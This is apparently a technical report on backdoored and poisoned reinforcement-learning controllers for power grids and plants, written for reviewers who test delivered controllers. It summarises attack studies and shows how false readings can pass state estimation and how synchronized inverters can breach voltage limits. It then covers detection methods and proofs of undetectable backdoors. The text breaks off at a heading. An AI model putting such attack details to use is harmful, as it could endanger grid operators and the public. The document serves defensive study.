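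Voltage varies across a grid because solar panels raise it where they feed in power and heavy loads lower it. An inverter, which connects solar panels to the grid, can raise or lower the local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that oscillates between equipment and grid without doing useful work. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), a learned policy has to keep every voltage within 5 percent of nominal on a simulated network with 20 solar inverters and 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. When the researchers falsified the policy's readings at run time, the method that cut the reward most did not cause the most voltage violations. A reviewer who tests a voltage controller should therefore measure violations as well as reward.

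Frequency is shared by the whole grid and falls when generation is short. As *Defense against DoS and load altering attacks via model-free control* (2021) explains, each control area combines its frequency error with the error in its power exchange with neighbours. In a common form,

area control error = (actual export − scheduled export) + B × (actual frequency − nominal frequency)

where B converts hertz to megawatts. If an area exports 50 MW too little, the frequency is 0.05 Hz low and B is 1,000 MW per Hz, the error is −100 MW and the area's generators need to produce 100 MW more. A learned policy would decide how to share out that increase. Generators also have governors that respond to frequency by themselves within seconds, so a backdoored policy couldn't immediately stop all correction.

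Demand response changes consumption instead of generation, for example by delaying car charging. It's usually the slowest of the three, which gives operators more time to notice a bad command, but one command can reach very many devices. In a thesis on learned demand-response controllers, Kiernan found that falsifying readings at run time could have significant effects and was hard to detect when the changes were small. Some controller designs resisted these attacks far better than others.

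Much of the work on learned power-grid controllers is still at the research stage. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) worked with transmission operators to build a test in which separate agents control substations and generators, and found that current methods struggle with it.

### GridTroj and the poisoned forecast

The closest published attack, GridTroj by Chen, Xie and colleagues, backdoors a forecasting model used to run a local distribution network. The model is a neural network that reads one to seven days of history and predicts the next day's solar and wind output and similar quantities in 15-minute steps. Ordinary optimisation software then uses the forecast to set the equipment.

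The attacker first looks for the part of the day when a wrong forecast would do the most damage. They then choose a real stretch of past data that would cause heavy losses if the model predicted it at that time, and adjust it slightly within physical limits. Finally, they train the model to output this false forecast whenever the recent history contains a trigger, which is a small change to up to three of seven variables, usually repeated on each day of the history.

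The trigger is active, so an intruder has to insert it into the data. Chen, Xie and colleagues argue that there would be many places to do this, because consumers and outside vendors run much of the equipment that supplies it. They assume the attacker can see the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the optimiser, but not the forecaster's design or settings.

The tests covered three tasks on simulated networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. The table shows averages over the four networks. "Excess cost" is how far the result fell short of the best possible decision, and violations are voltages more than 5 percent from nominal.

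| Task | Excess cost, clean forecaster | Excess cost, GridTroj | Violations, clean forecaster | Violations, GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage and reactive-power control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch (cheapest mix of purchases and storage) | 1.3% | 19% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both together, plus electric-car charging | 3.1% | 28% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The "cost" in that task includes a penalty for voltage violations, so the 87 percent increase doesn't mean that the network wasted 87 percent more energy. Violations rose three- to sevenfold but stayed below 1 percent on average. On this evidence, the attack is more often expensive than dangerous, although the percentages don't measure how large or long each violation was.

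The third task on the 33-bus network shows how the damage arises. The false forecast overstated the solar power available, so the batteries didn't charge enough before the evening. The network then bought power at peak prices and had to interrupt car charging. The transformer taps and capacitors, which control voltage, kept their normal settings. When the researchers assumed that the network couldn't limit car charging in real time, the optimiser found no workable solution.

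The attack was hard to see in normal use. Without the trigger, the backdoored forecaster's average error was only 4 to 16 percent higher than a clean one's. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data scored 0.504 and 0.505 at finding the poisoned data, where 0.5 is chance. Physical checks found almost nothing wrong either, whereas two earlier attacks sometimes produced obvious errors such as solar power at night.

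The paper doesn't report whether the clean forecaster also received the triggered history, so some of the damage could come from the altered data. In GridTroj, the optimiser still obeys the network's limits for the conditions it expects, and the harm comes when the real conditions differ. A backdoored policy that commands equipment directly would have no optimiser between it and the grid. GridTroj is therefore good evidence that a trigger can hide in realistic grid data, but it gives little evidence of how well a policy would learn one.

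### Triggers that obey the power-flow equations

Four years earlier, Bai, Wang and Li backdoored models that identify which power line has a short circuit (*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, 2022). They used a simulated 68-bus system with 86 possible fault locations. The trigger made the model output one particular line, wherever the fault was.

Bai and colleagues require the altered data to obey the power-flow equations, which link the voltages at all buses to the power flowing between them, and to stay within equipment limits. The data must also pass state estimation, the calculation that control rooms use to find the most likely state of the grid from many imperfect measurements. For small changes, the last condition is

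change in power readings = H × change in voltages and phase angles

where H is a matrix of sensitivities that depends on the network. If the false readings satisfy this equation, they describe a different but possible grid, and the estimator has no mathematical reason to reject them.

In the main test, the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data, or about 130 samples, and altered only one of each sample's 68 inputs. When the trigger was present, all three types of model output the line the attacker had chosen more than 98 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 and 1.8 percentage points for the two neural networks. It fell by 9.3 points for the third model, a support vector machine, and an acceptance test should reveal a drop that large.

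The attack alters only one input, but it would be harder to carry out than that suggests. The input is a current calculated from voltages, and changing it without disturbing the other 67 inputs generally takes small, coordinated voltage changes at many buses. The attacker would need access to many sensors, or to the stored data after the calculation. Bai and colleagues also don't report testing whether a working state estimator would reject the triggers.

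*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a clean-label attack, which leaves the fault labels in the training data correct. Checking those labels against maintenance records would therefore not detect it, although that check is a sensible way to catch the 2022 attack.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Two other studies poisoned learned tools that make grid decisions. Neither planted a triggered backdoor, so the damage appeared in normal operation. They still show which designs limit the harm from a corrupted model.

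*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power System Optimizers* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) tested attacks on three neural networks that replace the calculation of the cheapest safe output for each generator. Operators often repeat this calculation every 15 minutes. The networks differ in how they handle limits on lines and generators. In the table, cost error is relative to the true optimum, and distance is how far the answer lies outside the permitted region.

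| Design | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Distance outside limits, clean | Distance outside limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises violations during training | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| Corrects each answer in small steps (DC3) | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| Converts every answer into a permitted one (LOOP-LC) | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The attack was crude, changing the demand figures in the training data by up to 75 percent. Agah and colleagues considered this hard to detect because most of the scaled figures were small, but a utility that compared the data with its own meter readings would surely notice.

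The LOOP-LC result is still useful because a hard limit applies whatever the network has learned, so a backdoored policy behind one could choose only permitted commands. How much this helps depends on what the limits cover. The study's calculations use the "DC" approximation, which ignores reactive power and assumes all voltages are normal, so even an answer that meets every limit could leave a real grid with bad voltages.

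*Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to studying a poisoned demand-response controller. A learned policy set electricity prices for microgrids, small local networks whose members both use and produce power. The attacker altered the data from a small fraction of the microgrid controllers so that training pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Modest changes greatly slowed learning, and larger ones made the pricing business lose money. Members paid more, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand. The proposed defence finds and removes the training runs with the most influence on the policy.

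That defence might also weaken a backdoor that relies on a few influential records, but nobody has tested it against a triggered attack.

### One bad member of a team

If separate agents control different parts of a grid, a single backdoored agent might make the whole team fail. The evidence comes from games. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) trained a backdoor into one of eight soldiers in the combat game StarCraft. An enemy unit triggers it by moving west, east, west and east again at set distances from the soldier. For the next 20 steps, the soldier leaves the battle but stays in view, and some of its teammates follow it or stop attacking.

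The attack cut the team's share of wins by 91.6 percent, a figure reported as its success rate. Without the trigger, the share changed by only 3.7 percent. The reward during the attack combined two aims, lowering the team's score and changing what teammates did next. The first aim alone gave a success rate of 79 percent and the second alone 13 percent, so much of the damage probably came from the soldier's own bad play. The paper doesn't report how the team would do with one soldier standing idle, which would have been a useful comparison.

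*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) developed this attack further. In StarCraft, teams that had won 95 to 98 percent of their games won at most 18 percent when the trigger appeared. The attack's success rate ranged from 81 to 100 percent across three maps and three training algorithms. The attack also worked in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround moving targets. Neither group of researchers tested its attack on a power grid.

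Grid controllers affect one another differently from soldiers. If a backdoored inverter raises the local voltage, a neighbour without the backdoor measures the rise and absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage again. The neighbours can counteract the attack this way until they reach their own limits. Controllers trained as a team could lose some of this protection if they have learned to rely on one agent or its messages. A reviewer can test for this by replacing each agent in turn with one that issues bad commands.

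A backdoor can also be split among several agents. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, considered agents that train separately and then average their policies. Each malicious agent hides only one piece of the trigger in the policy it shares, but an honest agent that averages all the policies gets the complete backdoor. This attack, Co-Trojan, is also untested on grids. In experiments on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, it lowered scores about as much as TrojDRL did.

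The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. It limits the difference between the averaged policy and the intended backdoor to 2LB, where L measures how sharply the policy responds to changes in its input and B limits the size of the triggered inputs. But two sets of action probabilities can't differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the guarantee is uninformative whenever L × B is 1 or more. The practical lesson is to test the combined policy as well as each contribution, which would matter to utilities that train a shared controller without exchanging customer data.

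### A worked example with solar inverters

Suppose 1,000 household solar inverters sit at the far end of a fictional 11 kV line. Each can inject or absorb up to 2.2 kvar of reactive power, and all run copies of one learned policy. The voltage at the far end, in percent of nominal, is roughly

far-end voltage = substation voltage + 100 × (R × P + X × Q) / V²

where P and Q are the real and reactive power flowing towards the substation, V is 11,000 volts, and R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, both 1 ohm. On a sunny afternoon the substation is at 102 percent, the homes export 3.41 MW, and the inverters absorb all the reactive power they can, 2.2 Mvar. The far end is then at 102 + 1 = 103 percent, within the 5 percent limit.

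The first thing to establish is which readings could carry a trigger and how many inverters would receive it.

| Reading | Who or what could produce the trigger | Inverters affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local voltage | A neighbour with a large load; the utility, by changing the substation voltage | A few, or the whole line |
| Solar output | The owner; passing clouds | One, or a neighbourhood |
| Grid frequency | The sudden loss of a large power station | Every unit on the grid |
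| Message from the utility or vendor | Anyone who controls the server | Every unit that receives it |

Frequency is the most worrying passive trigger because all the units would react at once, when the grid was already in trouble. A policy that controls only voltage has little need for the frequency reading, so the buyer can ask the vendor to remove it from the inputs.

State estimation would stop some false readings. If an intruder reports a far-end voltage of 99 percent, the reading is 4 points below what the power flows imply. If the voltage meters have a standard error of 0.5 percent, that difference is more than five times the combined error, so the estimator should reject the reading. But if the intruder also makes the power meter show the homes importing 1.43 MW, the formula gives 99 percent too, and the false readings agree.

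Even a good estimator may never receive the data that contains the trigger. An inverter usually measures its own voltage rather than getting the reading from the control room, and many local networks have too few meters for a reliable estimate. The estimator also doesn't check prices, status codes or vendor messages.

Command limits are the next barrier. They keep each inverter within 2.2 kvar in either direction, but the backdoor can still switch it from full absorption to full injection, a change of 4.4 kvar. Switching one inverter raises the far-end voltage by 0.0036 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. If all 1,000 switch together, the voltage rises by 3.6 points to 106.6 percent, well over the voltage limit. The uncompromised inverters can't compensate in this example because they are already absorbing as much as they can.

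An attacker could do much less if the policy could only shift a standard control curve, rather than set reactive power directly. A training scheme from LBNL, a US national laboratory, uses this design, and the curve sets how much reactive power an inverter injects or absorbs at each voltage. Suppose the fictional inverters' curve does nothing between 98 and 102 percent and then rises steadily to full absorption at 105 percent, and the policy can shift it by at most 2 points either way. On the same afternoon, a clean policy shifts the curve down by 2 points, so the inverters absorb all they can at 103 percent, as before. The backdoor can shift it up by 2 points, so that the inverters absorb nothing until the voltage reaches 104 percent. But it can't make them inject at any voltage above 100 percent, and even if all 1,000 switch together, the far end stays within its limit.

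| Inverters that switch together | Far-end voltage, policy sets reactive power | Far-end voltage, policy shifts the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0% | 103.0% |
| 500 | 104.8% | 103.9% |
| 1,000 | 106.6% | 104.5% |

The risk also depends on how the policy gets its readings. The LBNL scheme trains one policy on the average of all the devices' readings and applies its command to all the inverters. If a deployed fleet worked this way, a household could hardly trigger a backdoor, because a 1 percent error in one reading out of 1,000 changes the average by only 0.001 percent. But anyone who could alter the average could trigger the backdoor on every inverter. If each unit instead runs its own copy of the policy on local readings, a household can trigger its own inverter, but triggering all of them requires a shared condition or message.

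For each line, a reviewer can divide the spare voltage by the effect of one inverter to estimate how many inverters acting together would break the limit. Here the line has 2 points to spare and each inverter can use up 0.0036, so the number is about 550. If fewer than that run the same policy, a backdoor in the policy can't break the voltage limit by itself under these conditions. The reviewer needs to repeat the calculation for the sunniest and most heavily loaded days, and for low voltage as well as high.

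The result changes if the policy can also switch the inverters off. Switching off 1,000 units on this line, each producing 4 kW, would remove 4 MW, too little to matter to a national grid. If a vendor had a million such units, the grid could lose 4 GW in seconds, more than most grids hold in reserve for a sudden failure. Assessing that risk requires counting every inverter that receives the same policy, including units sold under other brands.

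## Searching a finished controller for hidden triggers

A reviewer who can run the delivered controller freely can feed it readings until one set makes it misbehave. The simplest approach is to choose the readings at random. If a trigger fills a fraction f of the range that the reviewer tests, N random tests hit it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

Reaching 95 percent takes about 3/f tests, so a trigger that fills one millionth of the range takes about 3 million.

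### The cost of blind testing

At one test a minute, 3 million tests on the running plant would take almost six years. But if the controller has no memory, the reviewer can calculate its commands without a plant or simulator. The fictional pump policy is a small network, so an ordinary computer could probably calculate a million of its commands a second. At that speed, the times are as follows.

| Trigger | Share of the tested range | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
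|---|---|---|---|
| Three readings, each in a band covering 10% of its range | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under a second |
| Three readings, each in a 1% band | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 seconds |
| Five readings, each in a 1% band | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 8 hours |
| Three readings, each in a 1% band, in two successive samples | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 5 weeks |

The last row applies only to a controller with memory. Inputs that the trigger doesn't depend on make no difference to the number of tests. Nobody could test every combination of the server-room controller's 80 or so readings, but a trigger that depends on three of them still takes only 3 million random tests.

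Closed-loop runs in a simulator take much longer. If each test simulates two hours of the cooling loop, 3 million tests require 360 million steps. That takes ten hours at 10,000 steps a second, but six weeks with a detailed simulator that runs at 100.

Guided search can cut the number of tests if the controller responds partly to readings near the trigger. Suppose the pump starts to slow noticeably when three readings are each within a 5 percent band around the trigger. About 24,000 random tests would find the edge of that region, and small changes to the readings that slow the pump further would then lead to the trigger. But guided search is no better than blind testing if the controller behaves normally right up to the trigger. InfrectroRL's reserved neurons behave almost this way, and attackers can also train a controller to ignore near misses.

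Limiting the search to states the plant can reach also helps. If only 2 percent of all combinations of readings satisfy the heat balance and the pump's flow curve, a passive trigger takes up a 50 times larger share of that smaller space, so the reviewer needs 60,000 tests instead of 3 million. This search would miss every trigger that requires false readings that are physically inconsistent, so the full range needs a separate search.

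Longer runs are needed when a trigger spans several steps or its effect is delayed. They also visit more states, but not in proportion to their length.

### Training a policy to find the trigger

Instead of drawing inputs at random, a reviewer can use reinforcement learning to look for inputs that make the controller's reward collapse. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, did this for the two-player robot games in which an opponent's movements can act as the trigger. They froze the suspect policy and trained a second policy to play against it. The procedure for each game was:

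1. The search policy controls the opponent for 10 steps against two-legged robots or 40 against four-legged ones. At each step it earns the negative of the suspect policy's reward.
2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the software adds up the suspect policy's losses.
3. If a two-legged robot falls, or a four-legged one loses far more than usual, the search policy earns a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it pays a penalty of 1,000.
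4. Training repeats these steps up to a few thousand times, and the whole search then starts again from other random starting arrangements.

For four-legged robots, "far more than usual" means a loss above

median + 4 × 1.4826 × median absolute deviation

calculated from 500 games against a motionless opponent. The waiting period in step 2 matters because a backdoored robot may take many steps to fail. In tests on a two-legged robot, detection improved as the wait grew longer, up to 50 steps.

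Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies in each of four games. They found a working trigger for every backdoored policy and none for any clean one. The trigger sequences they found often differed from the attacker's but caused the same failures.

Searching from one starting arrangement was often not enough to find a backdoor. Guo and colleagues report that three starting arrangements were enough to catch every backdoor in one set of tests. In another set, which included backdoors with weaker effects, the success rate per start was as low as 11.6 percent for four-legged robots. At that rate, a reviewer would need 25 independent starts for a 95 percent chance of finding the trigger. A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on a 2018-era graphics card.

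The perfect separation of clean and backdoored policies is weaker evidence than it looks. In three of the four games, the backdoored policies had memory and the clean ones didn't, so some of the difference could come from the network design. In the fourth, sumo wrestling, the backdoored robots often fell over when the opponent did almost anything unusual.

Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about their method and made the triggered robot fail more slowly. After 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment, the search found nothing, but the backdoor had become much less effective. In three games, the robot failed hardly more often than a clean one. In a cooling loop, though, a slow failure could still overheat the equipment if operators didn't notice it.

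The pump has no opponent, so a search policy would instead control the heat load, the outdoor temperature and any readings that an intruder could falsify. Rewarding this policy only for making the pump fail would lead it to heat loads that no controller could handle. A better score is the in-house controller's reward minus the delivered controller's reward under the same conditions.

### Tree search

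*Plan2Cleanse* searches for triggers without training a second policy. From a chosen starting state, it tries an input, simulates what the controller does next, and records how much reward the controller loses. It then tries further inputs from the resulting state, building a tree of input sequences. It picks some inputs from anywhere in the allowed range and others close to the most damaging input so far. Finally, it replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably make the controller fail. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but it doesn't need the controller's weights.

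The table shows the percentage of 500 random starts from which each method found a trigger, with up to 1,000 simulated episodes per start. The radio-network controller assigns users to base stations and sets transmission power.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 59 | 60 | 95 |
| Two-legged robot | 3 | 61 | 99.7 |
| Radio network, backdoor activates easily | 1 | 95 | 94 |
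| Radio network, backdoor activates moderately often | 2 | 48 | 91 |
| Radio network, backdoor rarely activates | 1.5 | 12 | 74 |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies. On the four-legged robot, random search did as well as PolicyCleanse, so that backdoor was easy to set off, and a high score against it is weak evidence that a method would catch a careful attacker's backdoor. The last row is more relevant to a plant. Even there, the search succeeds because some inputs lower the reward a little and lead it to inputs that lower the reward further, and the paper says the search can miss rare triggers.

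Both methods also depend on what the reward measures. If a backdoor wore out the pump by constantly changing its speed, a reward based only on power and temperature might barely fall. The reviewer can add penalties to the reward for other kinds of harm, such as rapid speed changes or breaches of the 32 °C limit, without changing the controller.

### Signatures of a backdoor

Some detectors learn how backdoored policies differ from clean ones by examining many known examples of each, instead of looking for the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the largest test of this idea in TrojAI, a programme it started in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. Four TrojAI rounds used reinforcement learning, and *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft,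 Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes their environments in detail.

| Environment | Task | Trigger | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Cross a grid through a gap in a line of lava | Every input multiplied by a constant, or a constant added to it | 714 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Cross a grid with scattered lava | Five lava squares in a cross | 814 |
| Colorful Memory | Remember an object and find its match | A pattern of wall colours | 144 |
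| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Drive a wheeled robot to a target | Other moving objects flank or follow the robot | 240 |

The most relevant method for a small controller uses attribution signatures, which describe how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. Researchers collected ordinary states without the trigger and, for each one, calculated the derivatives of the policy's action scores and value estimate with respect to every input. They then trained a classifier to detect backdoored policies from these derivatives and a measure of how evenly the policy spread probability across actions. In their example, nearby lava lowers a clean policy's score for moving forward but doesn't lower the backdoored policy's score.

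Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 99 percent for this method on LavaWorld and 98 percent on Randomized LavaWorld, without retuning for the second. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would have an AUC of 50 percent.

Another detector uses only the controller's weights. It ranks weights by how well each separates clean from backdoored example controllers, keeps the best 1,000 and fits a linear classifier to them. Its best AUC was 100 percent on LavaWorld and 89 percent on Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is a pattern that can occur naturally. Like the attribution method, it gives a suspicion score but doesn't identify a trigger that the reviewer could test.

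These scores come from small grid worlds in which the policy chooses between a few moves. In each of the two rounds, the detectors also had more than 200 labelled policies to learn from, all trained by the same team for the same task. A pump buyer typically has one policy and no labelled examples.

The backdoors may also have been easier to detect than a careful attacker's. Ashcraft and colleagues put the LavaWorld trigger in two of every ten copies of the game used in training, while the sparsest reward attacks altered only a few steps in a million. In their set, clean policies stopped training once they reached the goal 98 percent of the time, but backdoored policies also had to learn the attack, so they may have trained for longer. A detector could be partly recognising that longer training.

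A buyer could create labelled examples by training dozens of small pump policies and planting backdoors in half of them. This works best if the vendor discloses the network's design. On simple images, the weight method exceeded 95 percent AUC with 20 training examples, after the software sorted the weights so that the order of the neurons didn't matter. Nobody has published a similar test for plant controllers. Reese and colleagues found that moving a detector to a new kind of model took significant work.

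In principle, attribution signatures transfer more easily to the pump, because each state has only five derivatives, such as the change in pump speed per degree of return temperature. If ten in-house policies all speed the pump up as the return water approaches 32 °C and the delivered one barely reacts, the reviewer has a good place to start searching. But a backdoor like InfrectroRL, whose neurons are off in ordinary states, should leave those derivatives almost unchanged.

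### Continuous readings and commands

A detector can look for a wrong turn in a grid world, but the change is less clear-cut when a pump policy commands 55 percent speed instead of 60. Liu and colleagues used a tolerance around the target command for continuous games, but a reviewer can't do this because only the attacker knows the target.

One solution is to set the tolerance by the consequences of a deviation. Suppose the pump runs at 60 percent speed, the flow is 100 litres a second, and the water enters at 25 °C and leaves at 31 °C. If flow is proportional to speed and the heat load stays the same, the return water reaches the 32 °C limit when the speed drops to about 51 percent. In this state, a drop of up to about nine points would reduce the safety margin but wouldn't break the limit. The tolerance differs between states, so the reviewer should calculate it for each.

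Triggers that last over time enlarge the search in a different way. The two-legged robot's movement takes 17 numbers per step, so a 10-step trigger has 170. For the pump, a one-hour trigger in heat load and outdoor temperature has 120. A reviewer can reduce these to a few by testing only simple shapes, such as step changes, ramps and pulses, along with the oscillations that a frequency sweep covers, but could then miss an irregular sequence.

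Of the recent detectors, Plan2Cleanse has the most useful results on continuous control, from the two walking robots. BehaviorGuard, which is mainly a run-time filter, also includes a test on simulated robots but lists continuous actions as future work. In both, the trigger was an opponent's movement in a game. No one has yet published results for a detector on a slow process with noisy sensors.

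### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better search methods can't find hidden triggers in every case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their first result applies to any classifier that the tester can query but not inspect. The attacker adds a check so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can query both. A tester is efficient if its work doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the key.

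The second result covers testers who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to models trained with random Fourier features, an older method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and trains only the layer after them. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one layer of random neurons, under a different assumption.

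Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. The first doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model. The second doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, and it fails if the buyer chooses the random numbers and can verify that the vendor used them. The proofs don't cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, although the first construction could be attached to a controller's command in much the same way.

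A plant's sensors also limit how much information a trigger can carry. If each of the pump's five readings has 500 distinguishable values, one sample carries about 45 bits, while a standard digital signature takes around 500. A signature would fit in a single sample of eighty such readings, or in a dozen of the pump's samples if the controller remembers them. In either case, the attacker would have to falsify the readings exactly, because sensor noise would spoil the signature.

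Rounding the pump's inputs to those 500 values also makes a complete search possible. Testing all of the roughly 31 trillion combinations would take a year at a million per second, or four days on a hundred computers. This works only if the controller has no memory and its inputs are rounded the same way when it is in use.

### A search plan for the cooling loop

Suppose the buyer has the delivered pump policy, ten in-house policies and a trusted simulator. None of the published studies tests the whole plan below.

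The search can start with 3 billion random sets of readings across the full range of every sensor, including fault codes and missing values. Running them through the delivered policy alone takes just under an hour, and running them through all eleven policies takes most of a working day. The software flags any command from the delivered policy that falls outside the range of the in-house policies' commands by more than the tolerance for that state. The in-house policies will disagree with one another in unusual states, so the tolerance has to allow for that too.

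The software then starts from each of the thousand largest deviations and changes the readings in small steps to check whether the deviation grows. A sharp change in the command when a reading shifts by a fraction of a degree is worth recording, even if the command stays within its tolerance.

The next stage covers states the plant can reach. A tree search sets a new heat load and outdoor temperature every five minutes for two hours, within the range that production and the weather allow. It then returns both to normal for another two hours. Throughout, it scores how much the controller differs from the in-house policies. The buyer should repeat this from at least 25 starting states, including a cold day with a heavy load, a restart after a shutdown and operation with one pump out of service. A second version of the search also falsifies one or more readings.

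If the policy has memory, the reviewer should also replay slightly altered sequences of readings from the historian, resetting the memory before each one. Without the reset, a trigger from an earlier test could affect later results. When a test produces unusual behavior, the reviewer needs to save the full sequence, the controller's internal state and the software version so that others can work out whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary failure.

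Before relying on the plan, the buyer should measure how often it finds a backdoor. A colleague who isn't involved in the search plants 20 different backdoors, including narrow, slow and passive ones, in the buyer's own policies and mixes these policies with clean ones. If the search finds all 20, its success rate for backdoors of that kind is at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it finds 18, the lower limit is about 72 percent.

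### What a clean result means

If 3 billion random tests produce no unexplained deviation, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that such deviations occur in less than a billionth of the tested range. This holds for single samples, the chosen tolerance and the exact version tested. It doesn't mean the controller is 95 percent likely to be free of backdoors, because an attacker could have chosen a trigger that covers even less of the range.

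Estimating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the search. Suppose the buyer thought it was 1 percent, and the search catches 86 percent of backdoors like the planted ones. A clean result lowers the probability to about 0.14 percent, or one in 700. If a real attacker would use a kind of backdoor that the search catches only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.9 percent.

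The acceptance report should list the ranges, run lengths, tolerances and kinds of trigger that the search covered, along with the share of deliberately planted test backdoors it found. The report can conclude that these tests found no trigger, but it can call the controller free of backdoors only if the reviewer has checked every possible input and can account for every command.

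## Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary failure

Suppose a search or an incident at the plant reveals that the fictional pump controller slows the pump from 60 to 15 percent speed on freezing days with a heavy heat load. At 15 percent, the water would eventually leave the equipment about 24 °C warmer than it entered, instead of 6 °C. An attacker may have planted this behaviour, but three ordinary causes could also produce it.

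| Possible cause | How it could slow the pump | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone linked this combination of readings to a low speed | Who changed the data, code or model |
| Thin training data | The log has many cold days but few with a heavy load, so the policy learned that cold days need little pumping | How many training records match the state |
| Flawed reward | The code drops the temperature penalty when the outdoor reading is below zero | The reward, recalculated for this state |
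| Simulator error | The simulated cooling tower works too well in frost | The simulator's predictions against plant data |

Finding a wrong reward or a gap in the data doesn't rule out an attack, because someone may have introduced it on purpose. A backdoor differs from a bug in being deliberate, which no test of the controller can measure. Tests can show where the failure came from, and records of who changed what may then show whether it was deliberate.

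### Triggers that nobody planted

Even without tampering, training reinforces any pattern that helps on the training data, including a coincidental one. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes how a classifier can learn a "natural trojan" from clean data if a strong input pattern appears with one label.

Triggers that nobody planted are common in classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of these natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet, mostly for images and text, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused 94 percent of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made another model classify 90 percent of them as negative.

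Some of the 315 are unsurprising, since one type of trigger replaces half of the picture. The count is also little help in estimating how common natural triggers are in plant controllers, which nobody has measured. A search can adjust over 100,000 numbers in an image, whereas the pump policy has only five readings.

### A blind spot in Go programs

The best evidence for policies comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it. It wins mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo does not detect. Human experts can copy the method.

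Nobody planted this flaw. KataGo learns by playing itself, and such rings are probably too rare in those games for it to learn to judge them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the flaw. Each worked against the original opponent or made attacks harder, but newly trained opponents still won. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searched before each move.

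| Defence | Games won by new opponents |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own extra training on ring positions | 56% at 65,536 visits, using a larger ring; 91% at 512 visits against an earlier version, using an unrelated trick |
| Nine rounds of training against fresh opponents | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits for a separately trained opponent |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

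The flaw may well still exist. According to KataGo's training site, its main run began switching to stronger transformer networks in August 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that this change alone wouldn't be enough to remove the flaw. In the same month, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, covered a livestream in which the champion Ke Jie said people can beat top programs with deliberately messy play, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. This is one player's remark, not a measured win rate.

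### A sharp boundary

A narrow backdoor might make the pump slow abruptly when one temperature reading changes by a tenth of a degree, but a policy without a backdoor can also react this sharply. A policy trained with a steep penalty above 32 °C learns to react suddenly near that limit, and one trained on logs in which an interlock stops the pump at a fixed temperature learns to copy the stop.

The Go experiments show how arbitrary a boundary can look even when nobody planted it. After nine rounds of training, the program beat all eight earlier opponents but often lost to the ninth, whose rings differed in ways that people found minor. A boundary at a temperature unrelated to any limit, set point or interlock is therefore more suspicious than one that is merely sharp.

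### The same action from many starting points

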